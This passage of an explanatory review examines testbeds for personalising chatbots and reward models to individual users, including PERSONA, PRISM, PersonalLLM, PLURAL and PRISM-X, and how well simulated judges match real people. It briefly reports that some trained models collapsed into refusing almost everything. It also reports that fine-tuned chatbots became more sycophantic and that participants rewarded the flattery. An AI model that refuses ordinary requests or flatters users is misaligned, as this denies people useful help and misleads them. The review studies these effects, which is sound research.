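The participants were imitating someone and were told not to give their own preferences. The experiment therefore shows that people and GPT-4 draw similar conclusions from a written profile, but not that someone who fits the profile would agree with either of them. A participant and GPT-4 might both expect a religious retiree to prefer a certain answer about abortion because they share a stereotype, and kappa would be high even if most religious retirees preferred the other answer.

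Some later descriptions of PERSONA make stronger claims. SynthLabs' *Dataset Card for PERSONAS (Synthetic-Personas)* reports a strong correlation with "real human preferences" and recommends the data as a substitute for them on controversial subjects. Shenfeld and colleagues cite PERSONA as showing that LLM judges correlate highly with human preferences. Testing that claim requires human judges who give their own preferences.

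Castricato and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of which models agreed best with the participants. They first describe GPT-4's agreement as high, then write that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large did better and that GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B were less accurate. Their caption to a chart of the same results lists Llama 3 70B both among the models with the highest agreement and among those with "relatively low accuracy". The range of 0.6 to 0.8 may well be right, but the results don't clearly support GPT-4 as the best choice of judge.

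### Could a method win without reading the persona?

In every PERSONA pair, the rejected response is a first draft and the preferred one is a rewrite. A reward model could therefore predict the labels by learning to recognise rewrites, without using the persona. This is an inference from how the team built the data, not a measured result.

Length is the most obvious clue. The team tells GPT-4 that the persona likes short answers and will hate long ones, and requires the rewrite to have fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the original. The same instructions apply to all 1,586 personas, so a diverse population in effect shares a taste for short answers. This may have been a sensible precaution, because a model asked to tailor an answer tends to add material and LLM judges often favour longer responses, so unrestricted rewrites might have won on length. But with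 the requirement, a shorter length becomes the clue instead.

If GPT-4 always followed the instruction, a program that always picked the shorter response would predict 100% of the labels, compared with 96% for the role-playing judge, which reads the whole persona. GPT-4 doesn't always obey length limits, so the program's true accuracy is probably lower. Counting tokens in the stored pairs would be an easy way to find it.

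The shortcut could distort a comparison in either direction. A pooled model that learned it would score so well that personalisation would appear to offer no improvement. A personalised model could also learn it and appear to serve each user well without taking their individual preferences into account. A chatbot trained on the pairs with DPO might learn mainly to be brief.

The human check doesn't rule out the shortcut of always picking the rewrite. If the rewrite comes first in half the pairs, two judges who always pick it will each choose the first response half the time and agree on every pair, so their kappa will be 1 even if neither has looked at the persona.

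A cross-persona test would show whether a reward model uses information about the persona. For one prompt and the rewrites for two personas, P and Q, the model predicts which rewrite P prefers and then which Q prefers. Each persona's own rewrite counts as the correct answer. A model that ignores the persona must give the same answer both times, so it is right once and wrong once, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. This holds whatever the model has learned about length, style or quality, so accuracy reliably above 50% has to come from information about the persona.

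PERSONA already contains most of the material for this. Each prompt in the training pool has about 79 personas, which gives roughly 3,100 pairs of rewrites per prompt. The labels would need checking first, because P might not prefer its own rewrite to Q's. Two similar personas may get almost identical rewrites, and Q's may be better written. People could judge a sample, and the test could leave out pairs where they see no difference.

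With less effort, researchers could also train a pooled model on the existing pairs and measure its accuracy on the test set. Accuracy near 96% would show that the stored pairs can hardly measure personalisation, while accuracy near 50% would mean that the shortcut is harmless.

New testbeds can avoid the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes preferred and rejected responses that are equal in general quality and differ only in how well they meet the particular user's needs. Human evaluators checked this. Current reward models struggled on the benchmark.

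### PERSONA Bench

The SynthLabs team also released *PERSONA Bench*, a test for models that write their own responses. The model answers a PRISM question for a randomly chosen persona, and GPT-4 then judges whether the answer needs revision to suit that persona. The answer must be personalised but subtle, so one that recites the user's profile should fail. The score is the share of answers that pass.

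Castricato and colleagues compared four ways of prompting a model, using 700 questions spread over 1,000 personas.

- **Without the persona:** about 5% of answers passed, with little difference between large and small models. Guessing would get 50% when choosing between two stored responses, so scores on the two tests aren't comparable.
- **With the persona:** the model answered directly after reading the full profile.
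- **With chain of thought:** the model read the profile and wrote out its reasoning before answering.
- **With a summary:** the model first summarised the parts of the profile that were relevant to the question. This gave the best results for every model tested.

The low score without the persona shows that the critic doesn't accept generic answers, but another cross-persona test would be needed to show whether it can distinguish an answer written for this persona from one written for someone else.

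The team had GPT-4o mini compare the summaries with the full profiles to find what was left out. Age and lifestyle were omitted most often, and different models left out much the same attributes. The team suggests that these attributes mattered least to the questions. That is plausible, but the models could also share a tendency to overlook attributes that do matter, and the analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

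Castricato and colleagues write in the text that chain of thought reduced performance, often badly, but according to the caption of their results chart, it outperformed direct answers. They also tested whether it reduced performance by making answers less subtle. Among 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, GPT-4o judged 33% of answers unsubtle without chain of thought and 36% with it. They describe this difference as having little or no statistical significance, but if there were 3,000 answers in each condition, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Even so, a difference of three percentage points is too small to explain a large drop in performance.

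Another test gave each model up to 16 attempts and counted it as successful if any of them passed. Llama 3 70B beat every OpenAI model tested, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were among the worst. This measure rewards variety more than reliability. If attempts were independent, a model that passed 5% of them would succeed within 16 attempts about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). All these models are now old, so their ranking doesn't show how current models would compare.

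SynthLabs later added a "comparison" test that closely resembles the cross-persona test. It pairs personas with known differences, asks questions whose correct answer differs between the two, and scores a model's responses against those answers. The company calls it the most reliable test in the package, though its documentation gives no results. Anyone can run the other tests from the open-source code, but this one works only through SynthLabs' server. Other teams can repeat it only while the company keeps that server running and leaves the test unchanged.

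### How many personas are there?

Castricato and colleagues use 1,586 personas in the abstract and in the calculation of 317,200 pairs, but their conclusion describes 1,000 training personas and 568 test personas, which total 1,568. The 568 is probably 586 with two digits swapped, since that would bring the total to 1,586. The COLING version has the same mistake.

The division into training and test personas matters more than the misprint, because the paper's description of the data doesn't mention it. In that description, every persona has both training and test pairs. By late 2024, the files that Castricato and colleagues had put on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, contained about 1,000 personas and 200,000 rows, which fits 1,000 personas with 200 pairs each. The other 586 personas don't appear to have been in that release, though they would have made a natural test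 of how methods adapt to new users.

A result "on PERSONA" could therefore refer to the population in the paper or the smaller one in the files. A team that wants to test on new users also has to choose its own split of the 1,000 personas.

### Limits and later uses

Castricato and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The population covers only the United States. GPT-4 may play Americans well because they are over-represented in its training text, so its performance may not carry over to other countries. It may also play members of marginalised groups less accurately, and synthetic personas can reinforce stereotypes. The human check covered too few personas to settle this for small groups. A random sample of 20 has about a two in three chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. The team also notes that kappa measures agreement, not whether a response is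 rich or appropriate, and that fixed profiles can't capture how real users' preferences change as they use a system.

In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) tested their method, HyRe, on PERSONA and three other sources of data. They call all four "human preference benchmarks", although GPT-4 produced all of PERSONA's responses and none of its labels came from people. HyRe attaches 100 small scoring layers to one reward model and trains them on ordinary pooled preferences. For each new user, it weights each layer in proportion to e^(−m), where m is the number of that user's example pairs that the layer gets wrong, so each mistake cuts the layer's weight by a factor of about 2.7. Lee and colleagues report a 20% improvement in accuracy across 32 datasets from the four sources.

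The rewrite shortcut could account for some of the gain on PERSONA. Suppose the rewrites are shorter and some of the 100 layers favour shorter responses. Those layers will make fewer mistakes on any persona's examples, so HyRe will give them more weight and predict the remaining labels better. It would improve for every persona without learning anything about them individually. One could check this by adapting HyRe to one persona's examples and testing it on another persona's pairs. Any improvement that remains isn't personalisation to the second persona.

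## What other fixed populations are there, real and simulated?

Language models wrote and labelled all of PERSONA's preferences. Other teams have fixed a population by recording what real people chose, by simulating users with written instructions or reward models, or by turning survey answers into preference pairs. Nobody can ask the recorded people about a new response, and simulated users have only the preferences their designers gave them.

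### People who chose for themselves

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual source of real preferences. Its 1,500 participants answered a questionnaire about themselves, then talked to 21 language models and gave 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per participant. They chose what to talk about, with some encouragement to raise their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered a participant's first message, and the participant rated each answer. The conversation continued with the preferred model, which produced more than one candidate answer to each later message.

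PRISM links a real person's profile, words and ratings, which no simulation can do. But because participants wrote their own prompts, it can't show how 100 people differ in their ratings of the same answer.

Another weakness of PRISM's later turns is that participants compared answers sampled from a single model, which are likely to be similar. These turns account for 70% of the choices. Counting one choice per turn, PRISM contains 27,172 choices, of which only 8,011, one for each conversation, come from first turns.

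PRISM's coverage is also narrower than its 75 countries suggest. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 40% of participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, while nine came from India, nine from Japan, and one each from Brazil and Malaysia. A method could fail completely for Brazilians without visibly changing its PRISM score.

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, fills some of these gaps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced it, reports 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, an annotator picked one of four responses. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. Of all the comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. Annotators explained 44% of their choices.

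Its most useful feature for a testbed is a set of 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people judged the same candidate responses. The team wrote only 1,146 shared prompts in English and had them translated, so the 2,582 must count different language versions separately. Comparisons between people are therefore safest within one language, since annotators in France and Brazil did not read the same text.

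The shared prompts also leave out the subjects on which people might differ most. The instructions for generating them excluded politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other topics. Annotators could raise these topics in their own prompts, but then nobody else judged the same responses. The dataset is therefore much less useful for studying how people differ over abortion than over travel plans or career advice.

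Meta's annotators were paid workers who could read instructions in English, even in countries where most people don't speak it. In India, 69% were men. Meta collected a second wave of data in autumn 2025 from groups the first had missed, and also selected 2,215 annotators whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match their countries' targets. It could not balance education, and about 42% of the American annotators had at least started a graduate degree. Because the second wave changed the population, results from before and after it are not directly comparable.

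The Reddit summaries that Dong and colleagues and Li and colleagues used are older and narrower. OpenAI collected them around 2020 to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and kept an identifier for each annotator. A few annotators judged very many pairs, so the data are well suited to testing how a method improves as it gets more of one person's choices. However, OpenAI trained its annotators to apply the researchers' idea of a good summary and monitored their agreement with it. This made sense for building a summariser, but it removes some of the differences a personalisation method should find. Community Alignment's annotators were instead told to rely only on their own opinion.

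### When the candidates are too alike

No method can learn a preference from choices between responses that do not differ on it. Suppose one user likes tradition as much as another dislikes it, and they score a response 5t and −5t, where t is how traditional it is, from 0 to 1. If two candidates have t = 0.50 and t = 0.52, each user's scores for them differ by only 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first user picks the more traditional response 52.5% of the time and the second 47.5%. Telling which user is answering with 95% confidence would take about 1,080 such choices. With candidates at 0.2 and 0.8, the scores differ by 3, and a single choice identifies the user 95% of the time.

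The Meta team investigated how often real candidates have this problem, using two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and family authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

The team began with 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or productivity tips. For each prompt it prepared three responses that took different positions on a value dimension, and added an ordinary response from Llama 3.3 70B. The polling company YouGov then showed 20 of the prompts to each of 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries. People's average positions varied widely in every country, and most of the variation was within countries rather than between them. When 21 language models answered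 the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people fell within the region the models covered, even when people further to that side than any model are counted as covered.

The spread among people is weaker evidence of lasting differences than it looks. Each participant saw only about seven prompts per dimension, and the analysis left out cases where they chose the ordinary response. If the scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, someone who picks at random on five to seven prompts will average around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 to 0.18. A population of random choosers would therefore also be centred on "balanced" and have members in every quadrant. Comparing each person's average across two halves of their prompts would separate stable tastes from this noise.

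The evidence that models offer little variety does not depend on people being consistent. Four independent samples from a model included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help. GPT-4o's four ordinary replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all opened with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind.

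To address this, the team used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The team asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinator then ranged from a suggestion to start with five minutes of the task to a defence of slowing down. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. Independent sampling would need about 23 responses per prompt to reach 60%, assuming that every draw has the same chance of being traditional.

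### Does more variety help a method learn?

The Meta team tested this on PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of candidates: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and deliberately dissimilar responses from Llama 3.3 70B. A judge built on GPT-4o chose the response in each set that best fitted one of the four values. The team then trained models on those choices and asked the same judge how often the trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training achieved nothing. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after direct preference optimisation:

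| Value to learn | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, dissimilar samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The team also tried a larger Llama model and three other methods. One put ten examples of preferred responses in the prompt, one trained the model to imitate preferred responses, and one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), rewarded the model for new responses that the judge favoured. Across the training methods, win rates averaged 53% with independent samples from one model, 56% with samples from 21 models and 75% with dissimilar samples. Dissimilar samples from one model beat PRISM's original responses in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was the smaller model with examples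 in its prompt, which did worse with dissimilar samples when learning survival values.

The GRPO results are not directly comparable across datasets, because the team had to adjust the penalty for drifting from the original model separately for each one. Training with the less varied candidates tended to collapse into refusals, and at low penalties some models answered "no" to almost everything. The team often used a stronger penalty with those candidates, which would itself keep the win rate closer to 50%. But direct preference optimisation shows the same pattern with the same penalty across datasets, so the penalty can't explain the whole effect.

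Using one judge for both labelling and scoring matters less here because the experiment tests only whether a method can learn that judge's preferences. On 120 comparisons, the judge matched the hand labels 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. The method failed to learn the judge's preferences from ordinary candidates but often succeeded with varied ones.

However, each model in the experiment learned from a single simulated user who cared about only one value, so the results don't show that a method can separate 3,603 people with mixed tastes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also acknowledges that the evidence for the remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem, because the evidence for the remedy covers only these two dimensions.

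In Community Alignment, annotators saw three deliberately dissimilar responses and an ordinary one in the first turn of each conversation, and four dissimilar ones in later turns. Dissimilar responses make annotators' tastes easier to detect, but they may exaggerate how much personalisation matters in practice. If a chatbot's usual answers are nearly identical, users who disagree strongly about dissimilar responses may barely care which usual answer they get. A testbed could measure both users' tastes and how much they matter in practice by including ordinary and dissimilar candidates for the same prompts and reporting their scores separately.

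### Users made from opposed instructions

P-SOUPS, the dataset that Jang and colleagues made for their 2023 paper on "personalized soups", guarantees disagreement by construction. It has six simulated users, in three opposed pairs:

- One wants answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the other wants answers for a specialist.
- One wants concise answers, and the other wants full detail.
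- One wants a friendly tone, and the other an unfriendly one.

GPT-4 chose between responses according to each instruction. If two users always make opposite choices on the same pairs, a pooled model predicts exactly 50% of their choices, while a model given the user's identity could reach 100%. Personalisation is unlikely to improve accuracy this much in any real population.

This makes P-SOUPS a good check that a method works at all. A method that can't distinguish someone who wants two sentences from someone who wants ten paragraphs has little chance with subtler tastes. Success is much weaker evidence than failure, because a method only has to recognise which of six known instructions apply. No user in P-SOUPS wants short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine, and a "new user" can only be a new combination of the same three preferences.

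### Users made from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted a larger population whose tastes would be harder to put into words. They drew 10,402 prompts from existing collections and had eight strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. Ten publicly available reward models then scored every response. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each reward model:

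R(x, y) = w₁·RM₁(x, y) + w₂·RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀·RM₁₀(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, RM₁ to RM₁₀ are the reward models' scores, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The user prefers the response with the higher total.

For example, suppose one reward model rewards directness and another rewards warmth. Response A gets 4 for directness and 1 for warmth, and response B gets 2 and 5, so the first model scores A higher and the second scores B higher.

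| Weight on directness | Weight on warmth | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | B |

The choice flips when the weight on directness passes two thirds. The weights are meaningful only if the reward models use comparable scales. If the directness model gave scores ten times as large, it would rank responses as before, but the user with equal weights would now choose A, by 20.5 to 12.5.

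In this design, every user can judge every stored response, so all users share the same 10,402 prompts. The eight responses to each prompt form 28 pairs, or 291,256 pairs in total, and computing a new user's choices takes only multiplication and addition. Anyone can rerun the ten reward models, so the same population can also judge responses that a new method writes. Zollo and colleagues chose open models partly to avoid GPT-4's cost and its changes over time.

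Each user's weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. One parameter, α, controls how evenly the weights spread. When α is very small, each user is close to a copy of one reward model, and when it is large, all users approach the same average. Most of the analysis uses α = 0.05. The sum of a user's squared weights shows how concentrated they are: it is 1 if one reward model has all the weight and 0.1 if all ten share it equally. Its expected value is (α + 1)/(10α + 1), which is 0.7 when α is 0.05. A population of 1,000 such users is therefore closer to ten tastes with variations than to 1,000 separate ones, and a method could do well by working out which reward model dominates for each user.

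### Are personas less diverse?

Zollo and colleagues compared 1,000 of these users with 1,000 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of short synthetic descriptions of people. They report that the personas' preferences were only about half as diverse. At least five of the eight responses were some user's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts in PersonalLLM, compared with about 30% for the personas. The gap was larger on another measure. A majority of PersonalLLM's users preferred the same response on about half of the prompts, while a majority of personas did so on close to 90%.

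The result is a useful warning for testbeds that rely on role-play, such as PERSONA (Castricato et al.), but it doesn't show that all persona prompting has this fault. A single reward model scored answers for every persona, with the persona included in its input. Developers train such models to score answers for a general audience, so the persona may have had little effect on its scores. A chatbot playing the same personas might have produced more disagreement among them. The gap also depends on α, since raising α makes PersonalLLM's users more alike.

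Simulated users can also be diverse without being realistic. Users who chose at random would appear more diverse than both populations on these measures. Zollo and colleagues did check that the variation had some structure. Prompts containing words such as "imagine" or "poem" divided users more than prompts beginning with "who" or "when", and a shared liking for long or heavily formatted answers did not explain the choices. They don't claim that the users closely resemble people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which computer vision made rapid progress even though distinguishing 120 dog breeds is not a realistic task.

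If all ten reward models score A above B, every weighted average does too, so no user in this population can prefer B. A taste that none of the models has learned, such as a wish for religious advice, can't appear however many users one draws. The users also have no age, country or history, so they can't be used to test a method that starts from a written profile. And they never change their minds, so their choices, unlike real people's, are in principle fully predictable.

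### Survey respondents as users

Large social surveys record the values of far more real people than any preference dataset does. In *MTPA*, Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos (2025) built a benchmark from the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and the American General Social Survey. They turned respondents' answers into short descriptions, such as a 45-year-old Frenchwoman with high trust in science, and placed these before questions from existing tests of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), social norms in different countries (NormAd) and stereotypes (BBQ).

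MTPA contains profiles but no preference pairs. It tests for side effects of personalisation by measuring whether a model's accuracy or bias changes when it is told about a user. It doesn't measure how well the model serves that user. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.90 without a profile to 0.79 with one, while GPT-5's rose from 0.80 to 0.87.

Those changes may come from a different answer to a single question. All four models' scores without a profile are multiples of 0.1, and the scores by country are all consistent with nine to eleven people per country answering ten questions each. If the test did have only ten questions, one different answer would move the score without a profile by 10 percentage points. The number of profiles is also uncertain. Tehenan and colleagues put it at over 200,000, but the three surveys they list have about 150,000 respondents in total. Their benchmark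 uses a sample of 50,000.

PLURAL turns survey answers into preference pairs. Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

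For each respondent and group of questions, a language model received the person's background and answers. It wrote five scenarios in which that person might ask for advice, each with a short response that followed from the answers and another that contradicted them. A second step expanded both responses into full-length advice. In one example, a worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred response advises against it.

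PLURAL puts both responses through the same steps, so it avoids PERSONA's problem of pairing a first draft with a rewrite. It shares two of PERSONA's other problems: a language model decided which response each person would prefer, and no two people judge the same pair. The prompts also often describe the person asking, so even a pooled model gets a good deal of information about the user from a scenario about, for example, a mother of two in a Zimbabwean village.

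The overlap exists in the original survey, where everyone answered the same questions. A later version could keep it if it had one scenario for each question, with responses that match the possible answers and labels based on each respondent's real answer. This would still assume that people's general attitudes carry over to their preferences between chatbot responses, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* calls into question. Someone who thinks children should be obedient may still want a chatbot to give both sides of an argument about parenting.

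PLURAL's stated size also needs correcting. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 pairs, but 2,000 people, 41 groups and five scenarios multiply to 410,000. The training data for individual countries, at 17,400 to 18,884 rows after filtering, are consistent with the smaller figure.

### Do real survey answers improve the data?

Agarwal and colleagues tested this for India. For comparison, they took about 1,300 personas from PersonaHub that mentioned India and ran them through the same two steps, without any survey answers. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on each set and had it answer 900 dilemmas. They compared the results with India's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of culture among managers in 62 societies. GLOBE has nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and long-term planning. An LLM judge rated the model from 1 to 7 on each dimension, and the error is the average distance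 from India's score.

| Training data | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub, 5,000 pairs | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 pairs | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all pairs for India | 0.943 | −27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, grounding in the survey reduced the error more than twice as much as using persona descriptions alone. The real answers may not explain all of that difference, because PLURAL's generator also received questions about values, while the other generator received only a description of a person and may have written about less relevant things. A tighter comparison would give both generators the same survey questions, with real answers for one and a language model's guesses for the other. If the guesses worked as well, the benefit would come from the questions. The choice of personas may also have weakened the comparison, because the filter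 looked for the string "india", which would also match people from Indiana unless the team removed them.

The test also uses only country averages, so a model could match India's nine scores perfectly while giving every Indian user the same answers. Respondents within each country differ from one another about as much in PLURAL as in the survey, but testing whether a method can use that variation requires scoring the method on each respondent separately.

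### The populations compared

The table includes PERSONA for comparison. "Shared items" means that different users judge the same responses to the same prompt.

| Population | Real or simulated | Shared items | Users | Preferences per user | Can it judge new responses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real | Almost none | 1,500 | Median of 19 choices | No |
| Community Alignment | Real | 2,582 prompts with at least 10 people each | 3,603 | Median of 67 choices | No |
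| Reddit summaries | Real | Few | Usually the 5 or 10 most active annotators | 300 or more | No |
| P-SOUPS | Simulated | Yes | 6 | Thousands | Yes, with an LLM judge |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | All 10,402 prompts | Unlimited; 1,000 in the main analysis | Up to 291,256 pairs | Yes, with the ten reward models |
| MTPA | Real profiles | No preferences | 50,000 | None | No |
| PLURAL | Real survey answers, simulated preferences | None | 2,000 | About 205 pairs | Only if researchers add a judge |
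| PERSONA | Simulated | None | 1,586 | 200 pairs | Yes, with GPT-4 playing the persona |

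## Do simulated people judge as the real ones do?

In every population above that can judge newly written responses, language models or reward models stand in for people. Testing how well they do this requires real people's judgments of the same chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants from PRISM and had GPT-4o play each of them in the same experiment. On average, GPT-4o ranked four chatbots almost exactly as the participants did, but it was much worse at predicting which chatbot a particular participant preferred.

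### Calling back 530 people

The participants gave their original ratings in late 2023 and returned in September 2025. They came from 52 countries by birth and lived in 32, with nearly half in the United Kingdom or the United States. Each of them talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 8B, with only Meta's own training.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a text about the participant in its instructions. The text gave either demographic details alone or those details plus a summary that GPT-4o had written from the participant's stated preferences, conversations and ratings.
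- **Pooled:** the generic model after direct preference optimisation on all of PRISM's preferences together.
- **Per-user:** the generic model after similar training that also learned a short numerical code for each participant, a method that Li and colleagues introduced.

The experiment's four rounds covered a subject of the participant's choice, the participant's values, a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing. PRISM had included only the first three. In each round, participants wrote an opening message, saw the four chatbots' answers side by side in random order and picked the one they liked most. They then talked to all four chatbots for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

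When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how a chatbot should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though daily chatbot use among them had risen from 5% to 32%. This reduces the concern that the two-year gap had made the training data out of date.

### What the participants preferred

| Chatbot | Chosen on its first response | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic | Average first response |
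|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | | | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

Training on PRISM's preferences clearly helped, but learning who had given each preference added little. On first responses, the per-user model did better than the pooled one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons. After full conversations, participants ranked the per-user model above the pooled one about 51% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 53%.

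The ratings did show a significant difference, of 1.46 points out of 100, but it depends on how errors are handled. In about 7% of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of a response. The pooled model had the most hardware errors, and an error in the first turn lowered a chatbot's rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues got 1.46 by adjusting for errors statistically. In their robustness checks, the gap is 0.90 when they exclude the affected conversations, 0.68 when they exclude every round that had an error, and 0.41 when they exclude every participant who saw one. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance in this experiment.

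The pooled model may have done well because a participant's messages reveal something about their tastes, as in the earlier example of pensions and exams. Kirk and colleagues suggest that returning participants may have raised the same subjects as before, so the pooled model was already partly personalised. PRISM may also have too few ratings per participant to reveal much about any one person.

Length explains much of the fine-tuned models' advantage over the generic one. An extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's odds of being chosen from 1.31 times the generic model's to 1.02 times, and the per-user model's from 1.46 times to 1.14 times. The adjustment may go too far, since some people do want fuller answers. It also removed the prompted model's disadvantage on first responses, so that disadvantage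 is poor evidence that prompting fails in general. The prompted models were small by commercial standards, and the team had not optimised their prompts.

Fine-tuning also changed the chatbots' tone. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the other two on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool). Participants gave higher ratings when either trait was stronger. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with 2.25 more rating points. A simulator that copied people's judgements perfectly would therefore also give higher ratings to flattery.

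### Measuring agreement between rankings

The team gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, description of their values, and stated wishes for how a chatbot should behave. In the "judgement" condition, GPT-4o read the participant's conversations with the four chatbots and ranked them. In the "dynamic" condition, it held its own conversations on the same kind of subject before ranking them. The comparison covers 1,855 error-free rounds from 497 participants.

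Kirk and colleagues measured agreement in each round with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time:

τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs)

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Four chatbots make six pairs. Suppose a participant ranks them W, X, Y, Z and GPT-4o ranks them X, W, Z, Y. The rankings disagree about W and X and about Y and Z, but agree on the other four pairs, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and random ones average 0. Tau gives no special weight to first place, so the team also counted how often GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite, which it fails to do in this example.

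| Source of the ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Favourite matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| The population's overall order, every time | about 0.18 | 59% | about 31% |
| GPT-4o, dynamic condition | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, judgement condition | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The second row, calculated from the win rates that Kirk and colleagues report, describes a program that knows nothing about the individual and always gives the same ranking: per-user, pooled, generic, prompted. In the dynamic condition, GPT-4o had a full profile of each participant and still got a lower tau than this program. In the judgement condition it did slightly better, but there it could also read what the participant had written and how each chatbot had replied. Running the same judge without the profile would show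 whether the profile helped.

The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because the program starts with the population's ranking, which someone would have to discover in practice. But evaluating personalisation requires more than knowing what people prefer on average.

The last row shows the team's measure of self-consistency, which compares each participant's ranking with the order implied by the ratings they gave the same conversations shortly afterwards. Participants could still remember their ranking, which may inflate the figure. The measure is also too demanding a standard for the dynamic condition, because a chatbot can do well in one conversation and badly in another. A fairer limit there would be how well a participant's ranking in one round predicts their ranking in another.

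### Why the averages still match

Kirk and colleagues fitted a Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings, to each set of rankings. It gives each chatbot a score equal to its probability of coming first. The participants' scores were 0.31 for the per-user model, 0.30 for the pooled one, 0.22 for the generic one and 0.17 for the prompted one. GPT-4o's scores had a linear correlation of 0.99 with the participants' scores in the judgement condition and 0.98 in the dynamic one.

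A simulator can match the population this closely and still predict individuals poorly, because its errors about individuals can cancel out. If it shuffles the votes of the earlier 100 people, who split 60 to 40, among them at random, it reproduces the split exactly but on average matches only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

A high correlation is also easy to achieve with only four chatbots when two are clearly more popular. Giving both fine-tuned models a score of 0.30 and the other two 0.20 produces a correlation of 0.95 with the participants' scores. The average length of each chatbot's first responses correlates with those scores at 0.99, so counting characters would have done as well as GPT-4o on this measure.

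GPT-4o's scores were also close to the participants' in absolute size, which a character count alone could not achieve. The typical error was 0.010 in the judgement condition and 0.012 in the dynamic one. However, the gap between the per-user and pooled models was also only about 0.01. GPT-4o put the pooled model first in the judgement condition and the per-user model first in the dynamic one. The participants scored the two almost equally, so the reversal isn't a serious error, but anyone proposing a personalisation method needs to know which of the two is better. Correlation is a poor check for this, because it stays at 0.99 even when the participants' top two scores are swapped.

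The error was more serious in a third condition, in which GPT-4o began each conversation with the participant's real opening message and continued it by itself. The correlation was still 0.95, but the prompted model ranked above the generic one. Participants had preferred the generic model in 57% of comparisons.

### Order, topics and manners

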